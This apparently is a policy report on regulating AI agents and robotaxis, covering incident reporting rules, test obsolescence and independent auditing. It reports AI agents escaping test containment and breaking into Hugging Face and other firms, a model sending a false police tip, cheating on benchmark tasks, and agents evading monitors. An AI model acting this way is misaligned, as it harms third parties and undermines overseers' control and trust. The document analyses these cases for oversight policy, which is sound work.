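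The public also lacks data on some failures that companies do record. Hatlestad (2026), a campaigner for public transport, complains in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that Waymo tells a second state regulator where its cars stop in traffic and for how long, but marks the information as confidential. A city therefore can't use these reports to see how often a stalled car has blocked an ambulance.

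Finally, an average covers only past driving. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so the cars now on the road may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. A software update can fix or introduce a fault in every car at once.

### What eleven harmless failures were worth

Waymo later reported the closed-lane problem to NHTSA in a recall filing. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or an injury.

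Eleven incidents without an injury are too few to show that such incidents are safe. By the method used for failed tests, they are compatible with a chance of injury as high as 24% per incident. At the October and November pace, there would be about 100 incidents a year. Even if only 1% of them injured someone, that would mean about one injury crash a year, quite possibly involving a road worker on foot. Outsiders can't calculate a failure rate because nobody has published how many closures the cars handled correctly, but the DMV didn't need that rate to conclude that the repair had failed.

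The California DMV could choose a narrow remedy because the state licenses driverless cars in stages. A company tests with a human safety driver, then without one, and then applies for permission to deploy its cars commercially. The DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's existing deployment permit (Potter 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Rides on ordinary streets, where the safety record is good, continued. To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

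California's DMV also proposed requiring 500,000 miles of testing for heavy trucks at each of two stages, according to FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*. A million miles without a crash would still be compatible with a rate of 300 crashes per 100 million miles, while the reported rate for American drivers in the RAND study was 190. The distance is a sensible condition for moving to the next stage, but it can't prove that the trucks are as safe as human drivers.

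### Which human driver?

Britain has chosen a more demanding comparison. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the government must write safety principles that aim to ensure authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and make Britain's roads safer overall.

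Waymo's benchmark is the average for all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Kalra and Paddock cite figures linking alcohol to 41% of fatal American crashes and distraction to 10%. A careful and competent driver would avoid many of these, so beating the average isn't enough. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how far they drive. If such drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's rate would be 64% lower than theirs, compared with 82% lower than the average. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if they crashed less than a fifth as often as the average driver.

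The British standard also covers conduct that does not show up in crash figures. The draft principles include obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). Under principles like these, an official could refuse to authorise a car that kept driving into closed lanes, even if it had hurt few people. The government closed its consultation on the draft on 9 September 2026 and plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027.

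### AI agents that left their tests

General-purpose AI models also had a series of failures in 2026. The best documented began while OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model used only internally.

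The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face caught it. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Hugging Face told law enforcement and published a warning on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible on 21 July, 12 days after the intrusion began and five days after the warning.

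Both companies kept correcting their accounts. Tom's Hardware had put OpenAI's delay at ten days, when the known date was the weekend of 11 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* traces how Hugging Face later revised the length of the attack, its description of the data involved and the role of outside parties. Hugging Face also softened its statement that the models had been looking for the answers to their test. A law requiring a complete explanation within days would therefore have produced a wrong one, but waiting for the complete explanation would have left other possible victims uninformed for weeks.

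Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had broken into another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three.

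On 9 October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

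These cases show that agents from several developers can enter real systems without permission, and that precautions at several companies failed. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and Anthropic had told its models that nothing around them was real. A customer's agent normally works under different conditions, which could make such behaviour much rarer.

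### Failures without a denominator

To compare how often AI agents fail, a regulator would need to know how many times they were run, just as comparing crash rates requires knowing how many miles were driven. Developers rarely publish how many times they ran an agent in a given setting, or how many of those runs went as intended. Five break-ins would make the same headlines whether they occurred in 500 test runs or 5 million, but five in 500 would suggest a basic fault in the model, while five in 5 million would suggest a rare combination of circumstances.

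AISI's July test is an exception because the institute published both the number of unsanctioned actions (19) and the total number of attempts (122). One attempt can include several such actions, so at most about 16% of attempts were affected. This figure applies only to that task, those models, and agents with open internet access.

Choosing the right unit for incident rates is harder for AI agents than for cars. A run may last a minute or several days, and an agent that can only read files has fewer chances to do damage than one that can send messages and spend money. A single rate for all runs would hide the higher risk in some of them, just as a single rate for all miles driven hides the higher risk at roadworks. A more useful report would separate runs by internet access, length and whether the safeguards were on. Companies already measure much of this to bill customers, so the extra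 cost should be modest.

The public AI Incident Database has collected cases since 2020 and had about 1,600 by July 2026. Regulators can use it to find out what kinds of failure exist, and testers can turn recorded failures into new tests. But the number of entries grows when more people use AI or more journalists write about it, so an increase doesn't show that the systems are getting worse.

### What companies have to report

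Reporting laws for AI cover different events and give very different powers to those who receive the reports. The table compares these laws with the American rules for driverless cars.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who sees it | Can the recipient investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on driverless cars | A crash with an injury, a tow, an inflated airbag or certain property damage | 5 days, or the middle of the next month | NHTSA and, for most details, the public | Yes |
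| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, since August 2026 |
| California's S.B. 53 | Injury or death after a loss of control or a theft of model weights, catastrophic harm, or certain deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which publishes anonymous yearly summaries | The office has no special power, but the attorney general can sue |
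| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text (not law) | Unauthorised access to weights, deception of the developer, loss of control, or serious harm | 72 hours | A new under secretary in the Commerce Department | No power to demand documents |

A voluntary European code of practice gives specific deadlines where the Act's is vague. Companies that sign it promise a first report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. New York's law will set a 72-hour deadline.

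The Hugging Face incident shows how much the reporting triggers matter. It injured nobody, so California's rules on loss of control and stolen weights would not apply. OpenAI would have to report it only if its models had used deception to get around the company's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could dispute each of these conditions.

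The European code's five-day deadline fits the event well. But the Act may not cover the model chiefly responsible, because it regulates models that companies place on the European market, and OpenAI used this one only internally. LawAI found similar uncertainty about the RubyGems incident in May, which OpenAI had not reported.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would probably require a report, because it covers loss of control even when nobody is hurt, but it would be clearer if it stated that an escape from a test environment counts. The AI Kill Switch Act also covers loss of control. Its other triggers include 10 deaths, $100 million in damage and sabotage of a shutdown order, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The Act exempts structured tests, which makes sense for an agent that misbehaves inside a sealed simulation, since the test is meant to find such behaviour, but makes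 no sense once the agent has reached a stranger's computer.

The effect of a reporting deadline depends on what starts it. California's deadline runs from the developer's discovery of the incident, so it would not have sped up the report about Philadelphia while Anthropic was unaware of the tip. NHTSA's rule is stricter because an allegation from any source starts the deadline, but it relies on witnesses knowing whose car they saw. Hugging Face could not tell whose agent had attacked it. An allegation could help only if the developer kept searchable records of what its agents do outside its own network.

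The driverless-car order also offers a way to handle changing accounts. It requires a basic report soon after the crash and an update the next month if the facts change. NHTSA expects updates to only 4% of its five-day reports on driverless cars, partly because the cars record so much data. Reports on AI incidents would need updates far more often, and a law should not penalise a company for correcting an honest early mistake.

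### Finding out why it happened

A report that an agent escaped doesn't show why. The model might have ignored a clear instruction, the instruction might have been ambiguous, or an engineer might have connected the wrong cable. Each cause calls for a different remedy.

American aviation divides this work between two institutions. Pilots and other staff can report mistakes and near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates and can demand documents and testimony. Witnesses have less reason to stay silent because the NTSB can't fine anyone and courts can't use its reports as evidence in claims for damages.

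A crash in December 1974 prompted the confidential system. A TWA crew on the way to Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines.

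AI companies were in a similar position in the summer of 2026. Each company was the first to learn of its own agents' escapes, and its competitors were running similar tests. A confidential exchange of near misses might have led other companies to check their test environments sooner. But a pilot who reports a mistake benefits personally from safer flying, because he will fly again. An AI developer may find it easier to fix the fault quietly, especially if the people at risk are strangers.

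In 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, to investigate computer security incidents. Its 2024 report on an intrusion into Microsoft's email service identified specific failures at the company, which showed that this kind of investigation can work for software. But the board's authority came from an executive order rather than a statute, and it could not compel anyone to give evidence. The department dissolved the board by memo in January 2025, during the board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telephone companies, and nobody has revived it.

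The NTSB has lasted almost sixty years, under presidents of both parties, because Congress established its duties and funding by law. An AI board that depended on an executive order could disappear as quickly as the Cyber Safety Review Board did, perhaps during an investigation that embarrassed an ally of the government.

No such board existed when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI chose its own outside reviewers. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's account of what the models had done, and METR and Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). These are respected organisations, and involving them was better than relying on an internal review alone, but a company that invites investigators can also decide what they see. The European Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every breach of containment, and it can fine them for misleading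 answers.

### Failures that nobody reports

The number of reports a regulator receives depends on how often failures happen, how often someone notices them and how often that person reports them. Suppose company A's agents cause 100 incidents and it notices 10, while company B's agents cause 20 and it notices 18. If both report everything they notice, B appears almost twice as dangerous as A, although A has five times as many incidents. A regulator who punished companies according to the number of reports would encourage B to stop looking for incidents.

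Reports can also bring bad publicity, new restrictions and lawsuits. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, which ARI (2026) published, a group of campaign organisations said that AI companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". The signatories wanted stricter laws and gave no count of missing reports, so the letter is not an independent measurement. But the two cases with the clearest timelines support their concern. A victim discovered the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic overlooked the false police tip for weeks.

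A regulator can estimate how many incidents it is missing by comparing two sources of reports. Suppose developers report 20 incidents, outsiders such as victims and security companies report 15, and 5 appear on both lists. The developers have reported a third of the incidents that outsiders found. If they report a third of all incidents, the total is about 60, of which the regulator knows about 30. This method, which biologists use to count animals, assumes that the two sources are independent. But developers and outsiders are both more likely to notice spectacular incidents, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Even so, the estimate would be far better than treating the 30 known incidents as the total.

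The method requires outsiders to have somewhere to report incidents. California's law and the FRONTIER Act both provide a channel for members of the public. But the FRONTIER Act would replace the state reporting duties, and its July text contains no protection for whistleblowers, so an employee who used the channel might lose their job.

A company can report fewer escape attempts by building agents that don't try to escape, or by training them only against the attempts its monitors catch. The second method may leave an agent that escapes when nobody is watching. Before treating a fall in reports as progress, a regulator should check whether the monitoring still works, for instance by having testers stage a harmless escape to see whether the company notices.

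### From near misses to disasters

Waiting for many disasters before acting would be intolerable, so other industries use near misses to estimate how likely a disaster is. The expected number of disasters in a year is the number of near misses multiplied by the share that turn into disasters. Both numbers are fairly easy to think about for closed freeway lanes, where a car that enters the roadworks at speed will kill someone if a worker is in its path.

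For AI agents, the first part is becoming measurable but the second is not. To cause a catastrophe, an agent that breaks into one company during a test would also have to gain access to something far more dangerous, avoid or survive attempts to stop it, and do damage on a large scale. No agent has completed that sequence, and the harmless incidents so far are too few and too varied to show how probable the later steps are. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to forecasts of extinction risk would apply in full to any forecast based on these incidents.

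The incidents still justify action on the early steps, because a regulator has evidence about those. Developers can keep dangerous tests off the live internet, verify that isolation works before each test, and report any agent that escapes. These measures don't depend on how the later steps would go. As with the freeway ban, the restriction can stay in place until the developer shows that it has fixed the fault.

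Near misses give no warning of a disaster that has different causes. For example, a regulator who studied only how self-driving cars handle closed lanes would not learn how they behave in a flood. Incident reports, like lawsuits, also come too late when an AI agent behaves well until it causes a catastrophe. Supporters of anticipatory rules are right about that case. For failures that come with warnings, the evidence-first approach is workable only if the law requires companies to count those warnings.

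## How quickly do test results go out of date?

Incident reports and test scores describe the models that existed when somebody collected them. A rule that relies on them will apply to whatever models exist when it takes effect, often a year or more later. By then the developer may have improved the model without changing its name, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, or newer models may have surpassed every system the lawmakers considered.

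### Time horizons

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results, which has the form

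p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. This is close to the real gap, since METR judged models with a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more to have an 80% horizon of 3 to 4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A law that required 80% reliability would therefore begin to apply about two doublings of the horizon later than one that required 50%.

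A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, and agents usually finish them much faster. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with answers that a computer can grade, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do every two-hour job. Results vary even among METR's tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

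METR's 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time since 2023 at 130.8 days. Metavert gives the latest figure, as of October 2026, as about 129 days (4.2 months), with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

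That figure is a poor guide to the newest models. The last measurement METR lists is from 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Mythos Preview and warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. The newsletter Understanding AI had anticipated the problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Without harder tasks, nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. Cheating also inflates the longest time horizons. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes on tasks of more than eight hours.

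Separate studies of AI hacking found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, which found that these capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 if any one model is left out. But only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

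AISI keeps its low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task in this series so it can compare old models with new ones. A regulator would need two sets of results, one with a fixed limit to measure the trend and one with a high limit to find out what a model can do now.

### From the first company network to the hardest

AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, show the pace of change less precisely but more vividly. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network. AISI then spent five months building a new range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Engadget reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The first time AISI used Zero Energy, OpenAI's two Astra models solved it in every completed run.

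Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate Windows domains for corporate, management and research systems, according to Help Net Security. The models started with network access but no login credentials, and their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research domain. They designed experiments to test hypotheses about the hardened services and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

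AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results don't describe the public versions of the models, which have working safeguards. The test network also had no human defenders and lacked the latest security patches, and a router mistake put the models roughly where an attacker would be after breaking in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI plans to separate breaking in from moving through the network afterwards in its next version of the range.

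These conditions matter a great deal to a company that wants to know whether it is safe, but less to someone measuring the pace of progress, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, attacked the same range and failed every time. AISI notes, though, that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

A conditional rule can treat one or two takeovers in 30 attempts as a warning and three as the threshold. But the OpenAI models that AISI tested on Zero Energy jumped from no successes to success on every attempt, with no model in between, so a regulator who relied on this range alone would have had no warning.

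Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, Help Net Security reports.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Most measurements of how fast AI improves use models that the public can already buy. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic, interviewing about 15 people and studying internal data on unreleased models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR stressed that this estimate was uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

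The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise.

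METR guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A regulator who watched only training compute would therefore have missed the change.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR could still tell readers that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings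 depended on it.

Outsiders can therefore check that one company's benchmark scores have been rising faster, but they have to trust METR for the stronger claim. This evidence is enough for a regulator to demand the full report. It would be a weak basis for a penalty, since the company would be entitled to see and challenge the evidence, and the public could not.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. A law that relied on the developer's announcement might have taken effect months late.

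### The arithmetic of delay

If a measure doubles every d months and a rule takes L months to come into force, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in the meantime. The table applies this formula to the published estimates. Most of the draft SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force.

| Doubling time | Source of the estimate | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 18 months |
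|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's first estimate, since 2019 | 1.3 times | 3.3 times | 6 times |
| 5.7 months | Lyptus, hacking tasks since 2024 | 1.4 times | 4.3 times | 9 times |
| 4.7 months | AISI, hacking tasks, February 2026 | 1.6 times | 5.9 times | 14 times |
| 4.2 months (129 days) | METR's latest estimate, since 2023 | 1.6 times | 7.1 times | 19 times |
| 4 months | AISI's analysis of METR's 80% horizons, including Mythos Preview | 1.7 times | 8 times | 23 times |

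Small errors in the doubling time become large ones over a long delay. METR's latest estimate has a confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, which implies 11-fold to 39-fold growth in 18 months. A change of pace has an even greater effect. If progress speeds up by a factor of k, growth of G over the same period becomes G^k. If time horizons sped up as much as METR's index, 19-fold growth would become about 60-fold at 1.4 times the old pace and 270-fold at 1.9 times. Nobody has measured horizons growing that fast, and METR's tasks are too short to reveal such growth.

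Harm doesn't grow in proportion to test scores. A model whose horizon goes from 1 hour to 19 doesn't cause 19 times as much damage, because harm also depends on who uses the model and how well its targets defend themselves. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks than on the tidy ones that suit a benchmark. Harm can also grow faster than a score. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed only about 40% more steps on average than Opus 4.6, but it sometimes took over the whole network, which Opus 4.6 never did. A legislature can use the doubling time to estimate how soon its test will be out of date, but not how much the danger will have grown by then.

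### Ways to keep a rule current

One way is to set the threshold below the level the legislature fears, like the safety margin in a conditional rule. Suppose again that the danger begins at tasks that take an expert 20 hours. At METR's latest rate, a rule with a three-month delay should apply at about 12 hours (11 to 13 across the confidence interval). With an 18-month delay, it should apply at about one hour (half an hour to nearly two hours), which would cover many harmless models. Margins therefore work well only when the delay is short. Developers lose little legal certainty, because the number is in the statute, but some will pay for safeguards their models don't need.

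Regular retesting limits how old a result can get. A released model improves only when someone changes it or finds a better way to use it, so a test every six months might be enough if nothing else has happened. The law also needs to require retesting after any material change. As AISI observes, capability can jump without a new release, and the later version of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as many times as the earlier one on The Last Ones.

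Running the tests is cheap. At the median cost, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000. Finding staff and building new tests is harder. A time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and as of May METR had not published results for Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Zero Energy took five months to build and was too easy for the best models the first time it was used.

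If tests are due at fixed intervals, a developer knows when the next one will come but can't be sure of keeping its permission to sell. A rule that requires a new test after a "material change" creates more doubt, because the developer has to guess whether a new tool or a small update counts. Lawmakers can reduce that doubt by listing the changes that count, such as new weights, access to new tools or a tenfold increase in the token limit, but they may leave out one that matters.

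An agency could update the thresholds and the tests without waiting for the legislature. Developers would have less certainty, since they may plan a training run under one threshold and finish it under another. Six months' notice would help, but at METR's latest rate the time horizon it measures grows 2.7-fold in that time. The agency may also leave a threshold unchanged, as the EU has done with its threshold of 10^25 operations. A statute could guard against that by making the old threshold expire on a set date unless the agency publishes reasons for keeping it.

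It makes more sense to let the numbers in a law expire, and keep the duties to test and report, than to let the whole law expire. If a law takes 18 months to start and expires three years after it passes, half of that time passes before anyone has to obey it. Developers know when their duties will end but not what will replace them, so they have less reason to invest in safeguards near the end. If the legislature can't agree on a renewal, useful duties disappear along with outdated ones.

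A law can cover models that a developer uses internally before release. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release was not an adequate way to manage AI risk. The models that sped up development at Anthropic were all unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. A rule that applied only from release would not have covered them while Anthropic was using them to help build their successors.

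Covering internal use is the only one of these remedies that gives a regulator more time, because the test happens earlier. It also creates the most uncertainty about when testing is required. A release has a public date, but a developer saves many versions of a model during training, and its staff may try several in a week. The law would need a clear starting point, such as the first time a model works on the company's own code without a person approving each step. The regulator would also receive trade secrets before the developer has earned anything from them.

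### Do anticipatory rules age any better?

Supporters of the evidence-first view can use the same figure to argue their side. If models change 19-fold in 18 months, anyone writing rules for models two years away is guessing about systems nobody has seen. A bad guess burdens every company the rule covers, while an outdated test result can be replaced by testing again. METR's finding about Anthropic also supports their case, because a compute threshold is a worse proxy for capability when the gains come from sources other than compute.

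Fast change is a good argument against putting numbers and named tests in statutes. A pass mark on The Last Ones would have stopped distinguishing the best models within months, whichever side had proposed it. The argument is much weaker against duties that don't depend on what models can do. A requirement to report an escaped agent, or to keep a copy of each tested model, would make as much sense in 2028 as it does now. Fast change is also a problem for anyone who would wait for evidence before legislating, because a legislature that starts drafting only then needs even more time.

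The rest of the disagreement is about how good the forecasts are. In the recorded cases from 2026, forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress. AISI was wrong about Zero Energy and had already revised its cyber trend upwards. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, according to thezvi. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but there is little sign of that so far. These cases may not be typical, because people are more likely to write about surprises than accurate forecasts.

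Some forecasts can't be scored. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports its author's earlier median estimate of 24 hours for the best 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours early that year, but METR's tasks don't give reliable results above 16 hours, so they can't show whether any model has reached 24.

To settle the matter, researchers would need a record of every forecast that a proposed rule relied on, written down in advance with a date, a probability and the test that would decide it. They could then check whether the forecasters did better than simply assuming that the existing trend would continue. They would also need to record how long each dangerous capability took to cause serious harm after a test first revealed it. Waiting for the test is the better policy if forecasts are usually wrong by a year and harm usually follows the test by three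 years, but rules need to be in place before the test if forecasts are usually wrong by only three months and harm follows within six months.

Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. A law passed on the day AISI published its Zero Energy results, with an 18-month delay, would take effect in June 2028, after the year in which he expects this to happen.

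## Who runs the tests, and who checks them

Keeping results up to date means testing more often. At present, developers usually test their own models and decide which outsiders may check the results. That is tolerable while the results are only advisory. Once failing a test can delay a product worth billions of dollars, or passing one can help win a lawsuit, everyone involved has a reason to pressure the tester.

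### What a tester needs

A tester first needs the right version of the model. The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit from which METR grew, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes the centre's view that it could not reliably judge the model's dangerous capabilities until it had tested the final version and done its own fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). A developer's most capable model may also be unreleased. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR their best internal models for an assessment, along with the reasoning those models write out before they answer. To measure underlying ability, testers also need a version without safeguards, as AISI had for Zero Energy.

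This access creates risks. A thief who steals a model from a tester may get it without its filters, and an agent can escape from a badly isolated test, as an OpenAI agent did before breaking into Hugging Face. Testers therefore need secure computers. They also need people who understand the threat, since it takes a virologist to judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work. Computing can be a small part of the cost of testing, as it was for Zero Energy.

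For a test result to have legal force, the tester must use methods that others accept and be free to show the result to a regulator or a court. A developer that loses permission to sell a model needs a way to dispute the result. Disputing it is especially hard when the test is secret, like the National Security Agency's classified benchmark for cyber capability.

### Developers, non-profits and governments

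Developers have the best access and can test a model every day while training it. Their tests have some value, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both published unflattering findings about their own agents. But a company that chooses the test, sets the pass mark and knows the launch date can stop looking for problems too soon, and outsiders may be unable to tell.

METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses, which is a good argument for letting outsiders test such systems.

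But METR's independence has limits. The companies provide its access and tokens. In the early 2026 assessment, they also approved which non-public information METR could disclose. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it asked the company to confirm the assumptions its assessment relied on, but could not publish the answers. Anthropic later redacted much of METR's evidence on accelerating research. METR has long described its early work with companies as informal pilots and argued that evaluators need formal commitments on access.

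Government institutes don't depend on developers for their budgets. The two best known are AISI in Britain and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre. Khan points out that the US government has classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers, but no guaranteed access to models and too few people with the developers' skills. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would make CAISI testing compulsory before release. But CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed CAISI would be little obstacle to a release.

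Congress could pay for more staff. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that an early draft of the FRONTIER Act, known as the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. He thinks the federal government needs to start building this expertise now because it will take years. Public funding protects a tester from pressure by its customers but not by politicians, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally seemed sceptical about AI safety.

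The fourth arrangement is a private verifier that the government licenses. The table compares all four, and its last column is based on the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act.

| What the tester needs | Developer | Non-profit such as METR | Government institute | Licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Complete | What the developer agrees to | Mostly what the developer agrees to | A legal right to whatever is reasonably necessary |
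| Secure facilities | Its own | Often the developer's | Its own, including classified ones | The developer can set reasonable security rules |
| Experts | Many in AI | Specialists in AI agents | Strong on weapons and intelligence | Must prove their qualifications, and can bring in specialists |
| Methods | Its own | Its own | Its own | Its own, with the Commerce Department's approval |
| Money | Sales and investors | Outside funding, with free tokens from developers | Taxes | Fees from the developer |
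| Right to publish | Complete | Needs approval for confidential details | Depends on secrecy rules and agreements | The developer publishes a redacted report |
| Disputes | Internal | Public argument | No special procedure | The Commerce Department can order another assessment |

Khan suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing, since there are only about five leading developers to cover. Advocates of licensing think competing specialists would keep up with the technology better than one agency. Government testers seem the better choice for weapons-related tests, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. The case for private verifiers is stronger for checking a company's management and records, which is closer to what auditors already do.

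### What the audit laws require

Illinois's law of July 2026 made it the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. California's and New York's laws have no such requirement (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The duty begins in January 2028 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The developer hires the auditor, who checks whether the company has complied. The state's attorney general, the only official who can enforce the law, can use a bad finding as evidence for a case.

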